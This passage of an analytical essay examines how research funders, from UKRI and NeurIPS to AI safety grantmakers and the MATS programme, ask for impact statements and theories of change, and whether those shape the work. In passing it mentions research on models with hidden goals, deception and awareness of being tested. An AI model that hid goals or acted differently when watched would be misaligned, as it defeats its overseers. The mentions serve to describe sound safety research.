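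The University of Westminster's *What we know about changes to Impact in UKRI proposals* gives a less flattering reason, that the statements "provided little benefit when making funding decisions". This is the university's paraphrase and does not appear in UKRI's own notice. The two reasons are compatible, because when every applicant has learned to write a good statement, the statements give reviewers little help in choosing between them.

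However, UKRI's notice offers no evidence of a culture change. Only about 14 months earlier, the STFC review had found that the system was struggling to produce rigorous, well-funded plans. That review covered only one council, whose researchers often work on questions with no obvious practical use. Other councils may have had better results.

Applicants still had to discuss impact, but in the main project description, called the case for support. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, which had come to see the old statement as a "one size fits all" approach, stopped treating impact as a separate criterion. Its reviewers now judged the "appropriateness of the approach to achieving impact" as part of the quality of the research. They also considered the project's national importance and whether any money requested for impact was justified.

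The change was smaller at STFC. In December 2021, STFC (2021) still told applicants that reviewers wanted "purposeful plans" and advised them to focus on specific outcomes that seemed feasible. UKRI consulted researchers in January and February 2022 about how they dealt with impact in applications and reviews, partly to identify obstacles. The University of Essex's *Impact in Funding Applications* tells applicants to use the case for support to answer much the same questions as before: who could benefit from the research, and what the applicants will do to make this happen.

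Merging the impact statement with the research proposal may help reviewers who know the field, because they can compare the promised impact with the proposed methods. But it also makes exaggeration harder to study, because researchers can no longer collect the impact statements and read them separately.

### What academics admitted

*Artifice or integrity in the marketization of research impact* (Chubb and Watermeyer, 2016) examines what 50 British and Australian academics said about writing impact statements. The interviews were part of Chubb's doctoral research, for which she interviewed 30 academics in the UK and 21 in Australia. *Interrogate your reasons for engaging in impact* (Reed and Chubb, 2018) dates them to 2011–2013. The academics were mid- or late-career, worked at two research-intensive universities and came from fields ranging from theatre to physics. Some spoke as authors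 of impact statements and some as reviewers.

Many of the academics Chubb and Watermeyer interviewed said that applicants almost inevitably exaggerated when their research had no obvious use, which Chubb and Watermeyer call "impact sensationalism". A British chemistry professor said of such claims, "would I believe it? No, would it help me get the money – yes". An Australian professor quoted in The Conversation's *Academics admit feeling pressure to embellish possible impact of research* thought that anyone too ethical to embellish would get into trouble with their university.

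Most of the complaints came from theorists and humanities scholars. An Australian mathematician had a practical problem in mind but described herself as "several steps removed from it". Applied researchers had less trouble, and some worked under industry contracts that required practical results. This pattern suggests that funders get the least reliable accounts of impact from the projects furthest from practical use, which are also the hardest to check.

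Some interviewees felt little guilt about embellishing their impact statements because they regarded the statements as separate from the research, and so could still consider themselves honest scholars. Others distinguished between lying and telling a good story. A soil scientist said a pure mathematician might need "a bit of imagination" to explain how their work fitted into a bigger picture.

Reviewers did not necessarily believe the stories. A languages lecturer said that some applicants ignored the question and others wrote "something that I don't believe". A biologist was told that his statement was "a bit exaggerated". But if reviewers assume that everyone exaggerates, they will also discount an honest applicant's claims, which gives her a reason to exaggerate too.

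Chubb thinks many interviewees misunderstood the policy, since the councils asked about potential impact without requiring a prediction. Some replied that explaining who would benefit, and how, amounted to a prediction. The instructions may have been reasonable, but the statements were still worse if applicants believed that only a confident forecast would win funding.

The study is good evidence that academics felt pressure to exaggerate, but weaker evidence of how much they exaggerated. It relies on interviews and does not compare academics' statements with what their projects later achieved. Many were describing other people's behaviour. Some may have played down their own exaggeration out of embarrassment, while opponents of the policy had a reason to make it sound absurd. One physical scientist called it "suicide beyond compare". Chubb usually writes "many" or "several" without giving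 numbers, and even exact numbers from two elite universities could not represent all academics.

The Australian Research Council announced its requirement for a 75-word impact statement in 2014, after the interviews, so the Australian philosopher who called it "virtually impossible" to write a grant application without lying may have meant the whole application. A British computer scientist likewise spoke of "a general overselling of yourself as opposed to specific claims". If she is right, removing the impact section would not stop applicants from exaggerating elsewhere in the proposal.

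Researchers may still use an exaggerated statement to guide their work. The team studying quarrels might promise the donor far fewer injuries than it expects, and still meet the station commanders because the plan included a meeting.

### Broader impact at a machine-learning conference

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, ran a similar experiment in 2020. It required every submitted paper to include a statement on the broader impact of the work, outside the page limit. Researchers submitting theoretical papers could say that they foresaw no effect on society. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021) notes that the official guidance was limited, and that other people wrote unofficial guides to fill the gap. The conference also disclosed little about whether a poor statement could get a paper rejected, though the statements may have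 influenced which papers went to an ethics review.

That study analysed the themes in a sample of 300 statements. Authors differed in whether they described consequences as good or bad, how specific they were and how much uncertainty they expressed. They wrote about privacy, jobs and the environment, but also about efficiency and robustness, technical qualities that a machine-learning paper might discuss anyway. Some recommended ways to reduce harm. *AI Ethics Statements* (2021) extended the work to all 1,898 statements and examined how authors' engagement with the task and choice of themes varied by subject, region and type of employer.

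Neither analysis could show whether writing a statement changed the research. Authors submit conference papers once they have results to report, so the statement could affect how they presented or released the work but was unlikely to affect which question they studied. Grant applicants write theirs before doing most of the research.

The conference soon replaced the statement with a checklist. NeurIPS (2025) tells authors that they don't need a "broader impacts" section and refers them to guidance on the checklist. According to the conference's main-track handbook, its code of ethics covers the effects of research on society and informs the checklist. According to *Paper information checklist*, a copy of the instructions, authors answer each question with yes, no or "not applicable", and the conference rejects papers without a checklist before review.

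A trial at the conference suggests that some authors will improve a paper if given detailed comments. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant* (2024) describes a language model that generally gave authors four to six specific points on each of 15 checklist questions. In a survey, 35 authors described specific changes they had made to their papers. Of 52 who reported on problems, 20 complained of inaccuracy and 14 found the assistant too strict. The paper does not claim that the assistant caused the changes. The checklist also covers matters other than social impact, so many of the changes may be unrelated to it.

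### The case for asking

Some of the researchers who had to write Pathways to Impact statements defended the requirement. One computer scientist told Chubb that it "forces people to think" about the end result while writing the proposal. Chubb quotes her as a sign that academics were becoming preoccupied with usefulness, but advocates of theories of change want applicants to think ahead in this way. A biologist said that researchers can't necessarily predict where impact will come from but "have to look for" opportunities for it. A statement that led someone to look would have been useful for planning even if its forecast was wrong.

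The Oxford post argues that Pathways prompted researchers to seek advice on working with the public, which university staff could provide. The 15 percent who requested money for public engagement are better evidence than general praise, because a budget request commits the applicant to something a funder can check.

Testing whether better statements led to more impact would require scoring statements at the application stage and following the projects for years. It would also require allowing for the likelihood that able researchers write better statements and do more useful work. Holliman's summary of the STFC review, which examined both plans and reported activities, includes no such comparison. Researchers were recording more activities by then, but the council still lacked rigorous and consistent measures of what those activities achieved.

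In 2014, Britain's national assessment of university research based 20 percent of each university's result on the impact of past research, judged mostly through case studies. But universities submitted roughly one case for every ten staff and chose their successes, so the cases can't show how often projects with good plans failed. Chubb reports that universities struggled to find solid evidence for projects that had not planned for impact or arranged to monitor it. If those researchers had written down at the start who might use their results and how they would find out whether anyone did, the evidence would have been easier to collect, even if the plan did nothing to increase the impact.

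## What do AI safety funders ask applicants to write, and does it decide grants?

AI safety nonprofits depend on very few people for funding. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that 30 to 60 people worldwide make AI safety grants and together direct hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Most of the large funders have ties to effective altruism.

Applicants to AI safety funders face much the same difficulty as the researchers who wrote Pathways to Impact statements, because a project may help to prevent a catastrophe without anyone being able to show that it did. *Grantmaking for AI safety*, by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, acknowledges that these grants are often hard to judge. A funder that can't wait for results has to rely on the applicant's reasoning, reputation or past work.

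### How the term reached AI safety funding

Effective altruists may have borrowed the theory of change from the aid sector, since many of them first gave to health and poverty charities in poor countries. They could also have got it from American foundations, which were using the format by 2011. A movement that compares ways of doing good would probably have asked how an activity leads to a result with or without the term. Application forms and published criteria can show when funders were using the term, but not where they got it.

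The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which advises Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and other donors on which grants to make, asked for a theory of change under another name. Its *SFF org funding application for 2021-H2* (2021) required organisations to give a "plan for impact", explaining how their actions over the next few years would improve humanity's long-term prospects and how the money they wanted fitted into that plan.

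By 2024, at least two funders in the movement named "theory of change" as a criterion for grants. Open Philanthropy, which became Coefficient Giving in late 2025, listed it first among its criteria for AI governance grants. Animal Charity Evaluators, which assesses and funds animal charities, scored applicants' theories of change when comparing applications to its Movement Grants programme.

A review of the programme by Giving What We Can, an organisation that encourages people to donate, revealed a flaw in that score. According to *GWWC's 2024 evaluations of evaluators* (2024), the theory-of-change score also partly reflected scope, or how much good the project could do. A high score could therefore mean that the applicant had argued each step well or that the problem was very large. Animal Charity Evaluators agreed to score scope separately in its next round.

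AI safety funders can make the same mistake. If a project might reduce the risk of human extinction, the size of the potential benefit can make a weak argument for it look attractive.

### What applicants write

Open Philanthropy opened its AI governance call in 2024. The theory-of-change criterion in its *Request for proposals* asks whether the project has a "plausible strategy" for reducing catastrophic risks from AI, and whether that strategy justifies the activities the grant would pay for. The second question is more useful for spotting a theory of change written as a formality, because an applicant can easily attach a good strategy to activities that have little to do with it.

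Open Philanthropy asked applicants to start with an expression of interest and advised them to spend no more than an hour on it. At this stage, staff focused on the theory of change and the applicant's track record and strategic judgement. Those who got through usually wrote a full proposal, which would take two to six hours. If staff investigated further, the applicant could still revise the proposal in discussion with the person handling the grant.

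These estimates assume that applicants already have a plan. An organisation that worked out its theory over several months and one that came up with it that morning could both finish the form in an hour. So funders can't tell from the form whether the theory came before the activities, which is the criterion in the timing test.

For research projects, Open Philanthropy also looked for some of the steps between the research and its intended effect. It expected many of the projects it funded to target a specific audience, and suggested asking whether any of the likely findings would have concrete implications for strategy or policy. A team planning to study AI companies' liability would have had to think about who would read the study and what those readers might do differently.

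Applicants for technical research grants had less to explain. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025), which offered about $40 million over five months, began with a 300-word expression of interest. Staff then invited promising applicants to submit their research plans, organisational structure, timeline and budget. They did not list a theory of change, though they might ask applicants to connect a proposal to the funder's motivations.

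Open Philanthropy had already written much of the theory of change itself. It described two situations that worried it, one with AI systems at about human level and one with systems far beyond that. It listed 21 research areas that it thought would help, with stars beside its favourites. An applicant who proposed a method for detecting hidden goals in a language model didn't need to explain why hidden goals were dangerous. This saves time, but the funder can learn little from 300 good words on a starred topic about whether the applicant has questioned its reasoning.

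The AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund) also lists theory of change first among its criteria. According to *Our grantmaking process*, the fund's grantmakers are "most excited" by people with a concrete idea of how their work could reduce AI risk, but they will still fund a sufficiently good project if "the case for impact is more vague". *Introducing the AI Risk Mitigation Fund*, the fund's launch announcement, gives this criterion in the same words.

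| Funder | Status of the theory of change | What applicants write |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, AI governance call | First criterion, from the first stage | Up to an hour's writing, then a proposal that takes two to six hours |
| Open Philanthropy, technical safety call | Not on the list of materials, but staff may ask how the project fits the funder's motivations | 300 words, then research plans and a budget |
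| ARM Fund | Favoured, but a vaguer case can succeed | No length stated |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2021 form | Required, as a "plan for impact" | One to three sentences, plus a longer attachment |

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's limit of 1,000 characters allows about 160 words. The five assumptions behind the invented police programme would fit in that space, but the evidence for them wouldn't. Three sentences are more likely to produce something like this, for an invented group that works on AI law:

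*We will publish a report on when AI companies should be liable for harm. Legislators will use it to draft a bill. Companies that could be sued will test their systems more carefully.*

This does not explain why the group expects legislators to use the report. Applicants had room to explain such reasoning in the longer attachment, which covered the organisation's history and how its plans related to the fund's mission.

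The Survival and Flourishing Fund asked for more precision about money. Applicants had to state how confident they were that they would spend the grant as planned, preferably with percentages, and explain what they would change if they got only half of it. They did not have to put a percentage on any step in the plan for impact, though the fund could easily have asked how likely the legislators were to use the report.

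### Does the theory of change decide the grant?

Funders' published criteria are some evidence that an applicant's theory of change affects grant decisions. When a funder puts theory of change first and checks it at the earliest stage, it will probably reject projects with no plausible connection to AI risk at that point. But many applicants will have a plausible connection, and funders must then choose between them on other grounds.

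Open Philanthropy evaluated applications "holistically", without giving any criterion a fixed weight. For training programmes, it expected successful projects to have a solid track record, a compelling case that the project would reduce catastrophic risk, or both. An organisation with a solid track record could therefore win a grant without a particularly compelling case. In October 2024, staff raised the bar for all applications because so many strong ones had arrived, so a theory of change that would have been good enough a month earlier might no longer have been.

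At the ARM Fund, one grantmaker writes an assessment of each application, rates the project from −5 to +5, and then invites colleagues to add their own scores. The fund approves a project if its average score exceeds a threshold, probably between 2.5 and 3. Because each score is an overall rating, it doesn't show how much the theory of change contributed. An applicant with a vague theory and an excellent record could average 2.8, and so could one with a clear theory and no record.

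Some of this vagueness is deliberate, because the ARM Fund will back projects that will probably fail but would be very valuable if they succeeded. It also values grants that teach it something. Its team was the first to pay for Robert Miles's videos explaining AI safety, when other funders doubted the value of addressing the public, and did so partly to find out whether the approach could work. An applicant in that position can't honestly write a confident theory of change, and a funder that insisted on one would have turned down a project the team now considers one of its better grants.

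Kim (2026), in *What's wrong with grantmaking?*, separates assessing a project's value from assessing the applicant's fit. A theory of change mainly helps with assessing the project's value. To assess fit, Kim lists questions about competence, references and how strongly former colleagues endorse the applicant. An applicant can't settle these questions by explaining the project well.

### The charge that funders judge informally

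Jason Green-Lowe ran the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group that suspended its work in 2025 when it could no longer pay its staff. In a series of posts that year on AI governance funding, he argued that the major funders use no formal criteria for most applications and choose largely by intuition. In a later comment he wrote that he saw no sign of more than a "vibes-based metric" for judging one organisation better than another.

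He had helped run grant competitions for homelessness services, where judges scored each application on a written scale. A housing programme could earn up to three points for enrolling its clients in health insurance, for example, and up to eight for providing the number of apartments it had promised. Applicants could largely work out their own scores. When AI safety funders turned his group down, they didn't give him any scores.

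The rejection letters he published are useful evidence because funders rarely explain refusals in public. In its letter, Open Philanthropy praised the group's thinking on policy but expressed doubts about its political skills and lobbying record. It also said the bar was especially high for advocacy groups of this legal type because their less favourable tax treatment makes donations scarce. It did not mention a theory of change. It did say that the group's strengths were a poor match for its activities, which could be a comment on the strategy but reads more like a judgement about the people.

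Other replies supported this. One of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's evaluators admitted to relying mainly on what people in Washington said about the group. Green-Lowe thinks funders gave far too much weight to one person's loss of interest in the organisation. If he is right, that person's private opinion influenced funders more than anything he could have written on a form.

He is an interested party, and this is one organisation's experience. A rejection letter is also a polite summary, and staff may have discussed the group's strategy at length without mentioning it in the letter. His claim that there are no formal criteria is too strong. He credits Open Philanthropy with publishing its criteria, and he reports that the Long-Term Future Fund, another of the main funders, rates applications from −5 to +5 and approves those whose average is high enough. It would be more accurate to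 say that the criteria lack weights and definitions, so nobody outside these funds can tell what earns an applicant a given score.

Green-Lowe sent a draft of his last post to the five largest institutional funders a week before publishing it. Several people corrected details, but he writes that none of the corrections affected his main point. He also reports the defences that individual grantmakers gave him:

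- One feared that applicants would exploit explicit targets. If funders counted meetings with Congress, advocates could arrange hundreds of pointless ones.
- A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund doubted that any functioning fund had formal criteria, and said his own fund deliberately employed people with different principles.
- Another grantmaker had come to think that estimates of cost-effectiveness were so hard to get right that best guesses would mostly have to do.

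The second defence is the weakest, because many public and private funders do use written scales, including the ones Green-Lowe had worked with. The first is more serious, because an AI governance group has nothing like a count of insured clients, so a funder would have to score things that are easier to inflate. Green-Lowe replies that a funder can add a measure of quality, and can overrule the total score if it gives a written reason.

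A scoring system wouldn't necessarily show how much the theory of change counts, because funders can ignore their own scores. Animal Charity Evaluators scored "impact potential" in its Movement Grants programme, but according to *GWWC's 2024 evaluations of evaluators*, the scores played a minimal role in that year's final decisions.

### What one evaluator saw applicants learn

The most detailed public account of how evaluators judge these applications comes from Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who evaluated them for the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2021 and 2024. He speaks for himself, not the fund, and describes the process as it was in those two years.

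Twelve recommenders, in three groups, took part in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 round (*SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2024). According to Zvi's *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round* (2024), each recommender estimates how valuable additional money would be to each organisation. Tallinn and the other donors decide how much each recommender may allocate. A computer program then takes the recommenders in turn, giving $1,000 at a time to the organisation where that recommender most values additional money at that point, until the money runs out.

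An applicant therefore mainly needs one enthusiastic supporter. If five recommenders consider a project mediocre and a sixth thinks it is the best in the round, the sixth will fund it, and the others can stop this only by persuasion. At the ARM Fund, five scores of 2 and one of 5 would average 2.5, which would not be enough. An unusual theory of change that one reader loves is more likely to be funded under the recommender system than at the ARM Fund, though the 2024 recommender process also included a simulated recommender based on everyone's average ratings.

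After the 2021 round, Zvi published a list of things that would help an organisation get more money, whether or not he approved of them. He advised applicants to ask for a lot, to tell a simple story about their impact that fitted the causes funders already supported, and to associate with insiders. Money was plentiful that year and he saw few great opportunities, so an application mostly had to pass a series of tests, and a clear story could nearly be enough to get funded.

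In 2024 he found many applicants doing what he had described. They asked for far more than they had ever spent, and told clear stories that linked them to credible people and avoided any suggestion of risk. So he marked down requests that seemed too large for the organisation and rewarded modest ones. He also gave extra weight to good projects that were hard to explain, because other funders would be more likely to overlook them.

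This resembles the example of the foundation whose applicants got a good template. Zvi was most confident when he had a signal that was very hard to fake, such as a major achievement he could check or the word of someone he trusted.

He didn't establish that his advice had caused the change. Nearly every organisation in the round wanted to grow, which would have raised the requests anyway, and an organisation may tell a clear story because it is well run. He thought the applications were consistently better than in 2021.

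Lack of time also reduced the influence of what applicants wrote. Zvi had well over 100 organisations to evaluate, and his decisions alone would direct about $1 million. He read most applications once, looked at some of the linked documents and moved on if nothing stood out. Even a promising organisation usually got no more than an hour on the phone. A newcomer with an excellent theory of change could therefore lose to someone whose work he already knew. Zvi recognised that his process favoured insiders and tried to correct for it, but doubted he had done enough.

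By then the fund had also added an earlier filter. A separate group could make quick "speculation grants", and an organisation generally needed at least $10,000 of these to enter the main round. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Charity Funding Rolling Application*, which the fund has since replaced, required organisations that wanted money from a round to apply for a speculation grant as well. The people making these grants had a reason to choose carefully, because the main recommenders' opinion of their choices determined how much they could give away next time.

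The sums have kept growing. Granted AI, a website that lists grants, reproduces a notice that the 2025 round would distribute about $34.9 million, well above the fund's estimate of $10 million to $20 million.

### Do the funders have theories of change themselves?

Green-Lowe thought funders were asking applicants for a theory of change while a large part of their own spending lacked one. He found it unclear who was supposed to read the academic-style papers on AI governance that they paid for, why those readers would then act differently, and how this would prevent a disaster.

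Funders publish some of their reasoning. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* cites the Nunn-Lugar programme, through which the United States helped to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons, as an example of how governing a technology can greatly reduce a catastrophic risk. Coefficient Giving's *Navigating Transformative AI*, the current page for a fund that has made more than 570 grants, explains why the funder expects AI to be so important and which dangers it hopes to reduce. But a successful precedent and a list of dangers don't explain how a particular paper will help.

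The technical safety call comes closer to a theory of change. In it, Open Philanthropy argued that deliberately producing misaligned behaviour in the laboratory would better prepare researchers to catch it when it arises on its own. It also gave reasons why today's methods might fail on more capable systems. The call's two scenarios leave out the step in which an AI company adopts the new methods, the kind of link a logframe's assumptions column was meant to expose. Open Philanthropy acknowledged another weakness, that its list favoured research areas its evaluators knew and might not contain the most important ones.

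A fund may also have good reasons not to commit to one theory, since it is reasonable to spread money across several in such an uncertain field. The ARM Fund's grantmakers disagree about which dangers matter most, when they will arise and how to reduce them, and the fund regards this variety as a strength. But applicants can't know which theory their reader will hold, so they may write something bland enough to suit any of the theories.

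### Fewer funders and shorter forms

An applicant for an AI governance grant could complete both written stages in three to seven hours. Paperwork therefore takes much less time than in aid, and fewer organisations need to hire someone to do it.

A document that takes so little time to write is also a poor signal in Spence's sense, because even for a weak applicant, an hour's writing is very little effort compared with a first grant of $200,000 or more. Funders have to judge the quality of the reasoning or rely on other evidence instead, and many know the field well enough to do both.

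AI safety applicants also have less need than aid charities do to rewrite a project for each donor, because their funders think more alike and pass applications to one another. Open Philanthropy told applicants that letting it share their materials with other donors would make funding substantially more likely. It also said that knowing its broad perspective on AI would probably improve their chances, and provided a reading list, though it expected many strong applicants to disagree with its staff. An organisation that writes only one version of its plan has less need to keep a second, private one. But if it has shaped that version to match its funders' outlook, no donor with a different outlook will question the plan.

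One funder's refusal can also affect another's decision. On its 2021 application form, the Survival and Flourishing Fund asked applicants which other funders had turned them down and why, and about past supporters who had withdrawn. These questions are sensible for a fund whose evaluators have little time, but they also mean that one funder's mistaken judgement can influence others, however good the applicant's theory of change.

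Once funded, AI safety organisations seem to have more freedom than aid projects under a logframe. Open Philanthropy, for example, doesn't restrict how organisations spend its general support grants. A team with such a grant could abandon a failing activity without the permission that the partner in Central America thought it needed. However, Open Philanthropy expects the organisation's future plans to stay close to its past successes, which may discourage a sharp change of direction.

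The lighter process also gives organisations few formal occasions to revise their theories. Open Philanthropy typically began with a grant of one or two years and considered renewing it once there was more evidence of success. It advised former grantees to ask the person who had handled their last grant whether to fill in the form again. The Survival and Flourishing Fund let returning applicants copy their old attachment and make "a few updates" to keep it accurate. Neither arrangement required organisations to identify a step in their theory that had failed. A good grant investigator may well ask about failed steps in conversation, but an outsider would find no record of it. Zvi thinks regular reviews of an organisation's track record make long and risky research harder to sustain, because they put the organisation under constant pressure to justify its existence.

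Some grantmakers are involved long before an application arrives. Hazell describes looking for people to found new organisations, designing funding programmes and giving grantees strategic advice. A funder that does this may have helped write the theory of change it later approves. This makes the test of authorship hard to apply, because the founder may sincerely share the funder's theory or may have accepted it to get the money.

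## Does the work of AI safety groups follow the theories of change they state?

A researcher could answer this question directly by comparing fifty successful AI safety grant applications with what each group did over the next two years. Individual cases are weaker evidence, but they can show what happens to a theory of change after someone writes it.

Two cases have a useful public record. Researchers at AI companies have argued for years about how studying a model's inner workings would make AI safer, though they had no grant reviewer to satisfy. MATS, a grant-funded training programme for AI safety researchers, required its scholars to write theories of change and had former scholars mark them.

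### Nineteen reasons to look inside a model

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside AI models. A model turns a question into an answer through a huge number of arithmetic steps that no person designed. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what those steps do.

Neel Nanda's *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (2022) lists 19 arguments he had heard for why interpretability research would reduce the risk of a catastrophe. "Theory of impact" here means much the same as "theory of change". One argument is that if researchers can read a model's inner workings, they may detect deception even when its answers look honest. Another is that understanding today's systems will help them predict future ones.

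Nanda was already an interpretability researcher when he compiled the list, so the reasons came after the work, at least in written form. He called the list a preliminary step toward thinking more clearly about why the work mattered, and stressed that it gave his own opinion, not that of the AI company Anthropic. *Impact stories for model internals* describes a similar exercise at a workshop for AI researchers in the summer of 2023. Many participants were already excited about interpretability, and the organiser wanted to help them think through what they were aiming for and why.

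Both theories of change were written after the work had been chosen, although no donor had asked for either. Grant applications are evidently not the only reason theories of change come late. Researchers often become interested in a problem first and look for reasons it matters afterwards.

Nanda later wrote that the list had taken him one to three hours, and that some of its theories were much more important than others. He was undecided about how much researchers should think about theories of impact day to day, but he preferred having several in mind to planning backwards from a single fragile one.

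Having several arguments helps less if they all depend on the same condition. As a hypothetical example, if each of the 19 arguments had only a 5 percent chance of being right, and they were independent, the chance that at least one was right would be 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or about 62 percent. If every argument also required researchers to understand a large model thoroughly, and the chance of that were one in ten, the total would fall to about 6 percent. Adding a twentieth argument with the same requirement would hardly raise it.

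A long list of arguments also makes it easier to carry on after one fails. A researcher still has 18 others, so the research doesn't have to change unless an assumption that most of them share turns out to be false.

### An attack, and a change two years later

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) started from Nanda's list and disputed nearly everything on it. Segerie objected that researchers mostly used interpretability to explain a model's behaviour after the fact, and that it had shown little predictive power. He also thought researchers should pursue each objective separately. Someone who wants to catch deception, for example, should look for the best way to catch it, which may not involve interpretability. He added that successful interpretability could help people build more capable models, and so might do harm.

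Segerie admitted that he had erred toward overly strong claims to start a discussion, and he thanked Nanda and others for feedback. Advocates of theories of change hope for roughly this kind of exchange.

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, replied that this was "very much the wrong type of reasoning" about novel research, because a breakthrough opens up possibilities that are very hard to imagine beforehand. A later post, *Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, disputed how much Segerie had to prove. It argued that a critic who rejects the whole field has to show that interpretability would make no noticeable difference in the vast majority of possible futures, while a defender only has to show that it would help under plausible assumptions.

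In late 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which included Nanda, announced that it had changed direction over the previous year. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that the team thinks matter directly for the safe development of highly capable AI. The team now measures progress with proxy tasks, which stand in for the eventual goal and which researchers can test on today's models. For instance, to practise catching deception, one group might train a model to keep a secret while another tries to discover it.

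The team recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as questioning the model or reading its written reasoning, and developing new methods only when those fail. Researchers can still follow their curiosity, but they should set a time limit and then check their findings on a proxy task.

*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) bases its argument partly on an experience at Anthropic. Researchers there were studying a Claude Sonnet model's awareness of being tested, and found that steering, a simple technique that pushes the model's internal activity in a chosen direction, worked better than complex methods. In his introduction to an interview with Nanda, the podcast host Robert Wiblin reports that Nanda now thinks the most ambitious vision for interpretability is probably dead, and no longer sees a path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking.

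Many of the arguments for interpretability are weaker if researchers can't reach that kind of understanding. The team lost confidence in a shared assumption and changed its work, which meets the test of consequence. It had no grant to renew, so a donor's paperwork can't explain the change. The assumption hasn't clearly failed, though, and an interpretability researcher at OpenAI kept arguing for the ambitious approach.

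The change was also limited. The team chooses problems partly by asking what its members are unusually good at, and it describes the new approach as the natural one for people with their training. A group that started with the goal of making AI safe, and had no existing skills it wanted to use, might have chosen something else. But the team's new remit includes a good deal of work that isn't mechanistic interpretability, so the team did more than find new reasons for its old work.

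It is hard to tell whether Segerie's criticism contributed. Nanda had known Segerie's arguments for more than two years, and the use of proxy tasks resembles Segerie's advice to pursue each objective directly. But Nanda argued from experimental results, and the long delay suggests that the team learned more from its own research than from the criticism. The team had already changed its work by the time it published its new theory, so the document recorded a decision and perhaps helped to persuade others to follow.

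Critics of the new direction worry about what it will exclude. A commenter on the team's post argued that it is nearly impossible to identify a theory of change in advance for the most important breakthroughs, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to write one. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that when researchers pursue both understanding and good scores on tasks, they end up putting the scores first. Work then survives if it beat the simple methods, whether or not anyone understands the model better. Gasper similarly complained that funders who use logframes hold projects to whatever is easy to check.

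Others think the field needs more of this pressure. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues report growing concern that much interpretability research has had no practical effect. They propose judging such research by whether its findings help people make concrete decisions outside the field.

Company researchers presumably have to justify their budgets to managers, and they want colleagues elsewhere to respect their choices. But without a donor, they could state 19 rough arguments in an afternoon, let a critic attack them in public and later say that their most ambitious hope had probably failed. An applicant trying to win a grant has good reason to avoid doing any of these things.

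### A theory of change worth 40 marks

MATS pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced researchers, who mentor them for a few months, mostly in Berkeley, California. Its donors have included Open Philanthropy. Halfway through the program's main phase, each participant had to submit a research plan that described a way AI could cause great harm, a theory of change for reducing that danger, and a project to carry it out.

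Some scholars in the summer 2023 MATS cohort treated their plans as a formality, according to *MATS Summer 2023 Postmortem*. The 60 scholars averaged 74 out of 100, losing the most marks on the danger and the theory of change and doing better on the practical part. Staff used the marks to help decide who could stay for an extension of several months. Some scholars neglected the plan because they didn't intend to apply, or because they already had funding and didn't expect the plan to matter much. Some mentors told their scholars to give it a low priority and get on with their research.

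A scholar who neglects the plan once it no longer affects his prospects is treating it as part of the selection process. The others may not have done the same. The postmortem gives no count, so "some" could be three people or twenty.

The next cohort's marks were similar. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, reports that ten former scholars marked the plans and that the median was 76 out of 100. The median for the theory of change was 32 out of 40, the same as for the planned activities.

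MATS's *Research Plan* (2024), the assignment for the following summer, shows what the markers looked for. A good theory of change explained how the research would affect the chosen danger, named the assumptions this depended on, and described how the project might fail and what the scholar would do about it. Markers also considered whether the planned results would be enough to judge the project's success. Most funders in the field ask less searching questions on their first forms. MATS expected the plan to take five to eight hours and run two to five pages.

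But scholars answered the questions after choosing a project, and the assignment told them to justify the choice. Only about a quarter of the summer 2023 scholars said they had complete control over their research direction. Another quarter worked on a project that their mentor had assigned or that they had picked from a list, and the rest were somewhere in between. A scholar with an assigned project had to write a theory of change for the mentor's decision, which can be good practice in reasoning but can hardly guide a choice already made.

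MATS stated that the plan was also practice for fundraising. Staff designed it to resemble an ideal application to the Long-Term Future Fund, and told scholars it was important to explain their research in a way that would appeal to funders. Scholars therefore had to expose a project's weaknesses and make the case for funding it in the same five pages. They could depart somewhat from their plans later, and the mentor's opinion remained the main basis for deciding who could continue.

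The fundraising practice seems to have worked. At the start of the winter programme, 69 percent of scholars felt unconfident about submitting a grant proposal, and by the end 82 percent felt confident. Rocket and colleagues attribute improvements in grant writing to the research plan and related workshops. Forty-two scholars, many of them reusing parts of their plans, applied to the Long-Term Future Fund to continue their work, and 30 succeeded.

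Scholars' ratings of their own theories of change rose by an average of 1.25 points on a ten-point scale, less than their ratings for technical skill, knowledge of the field or judgement about research. Self-ratings may reflect confidence rather than ability, and the programme had no comparison group. Still, the figures are consistent with an exercise that teaches people to write theories of change somewhat better than it teaches them to plan with one.

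A few comments point the other way. One scholar in the summer cohort had become "more critical about thinking if what I'm doing fixes anything." Another, who had favoured research programmes that were too grand, had become more realistic. A winter scholar valued the staff member who had encouraged the team to think about its theory of change. The scholars were describing the whole programme, in which they argued about such questions with mentors and one another every day, so the written plan may have contributed little.

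MATS kept the exercise for years. It told applicants to its eighth cohort that the plan would "guide their work during the remainder of the program", and staff graded the ninth cohort's plans against new, more ambitious criteria. It is less clear whether the exercise continued after that. For the summer of 2026, *Applying to MATS* mentions two milestones and says that "in the past" the first was a project proposal or research plan.

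### Did better plans go with better research?

MATS's *D6 — Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* (May 2026) compares the marks for research plans with two later measures of success. It draws on MATS's records, but it is unsigned and appears on a separate website from the programme's own. It uses rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures put people in exactly the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

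| Cohort | Fellows compared | Plan marks and mentors' ratings | Plan marks and having a publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 72 to 76 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
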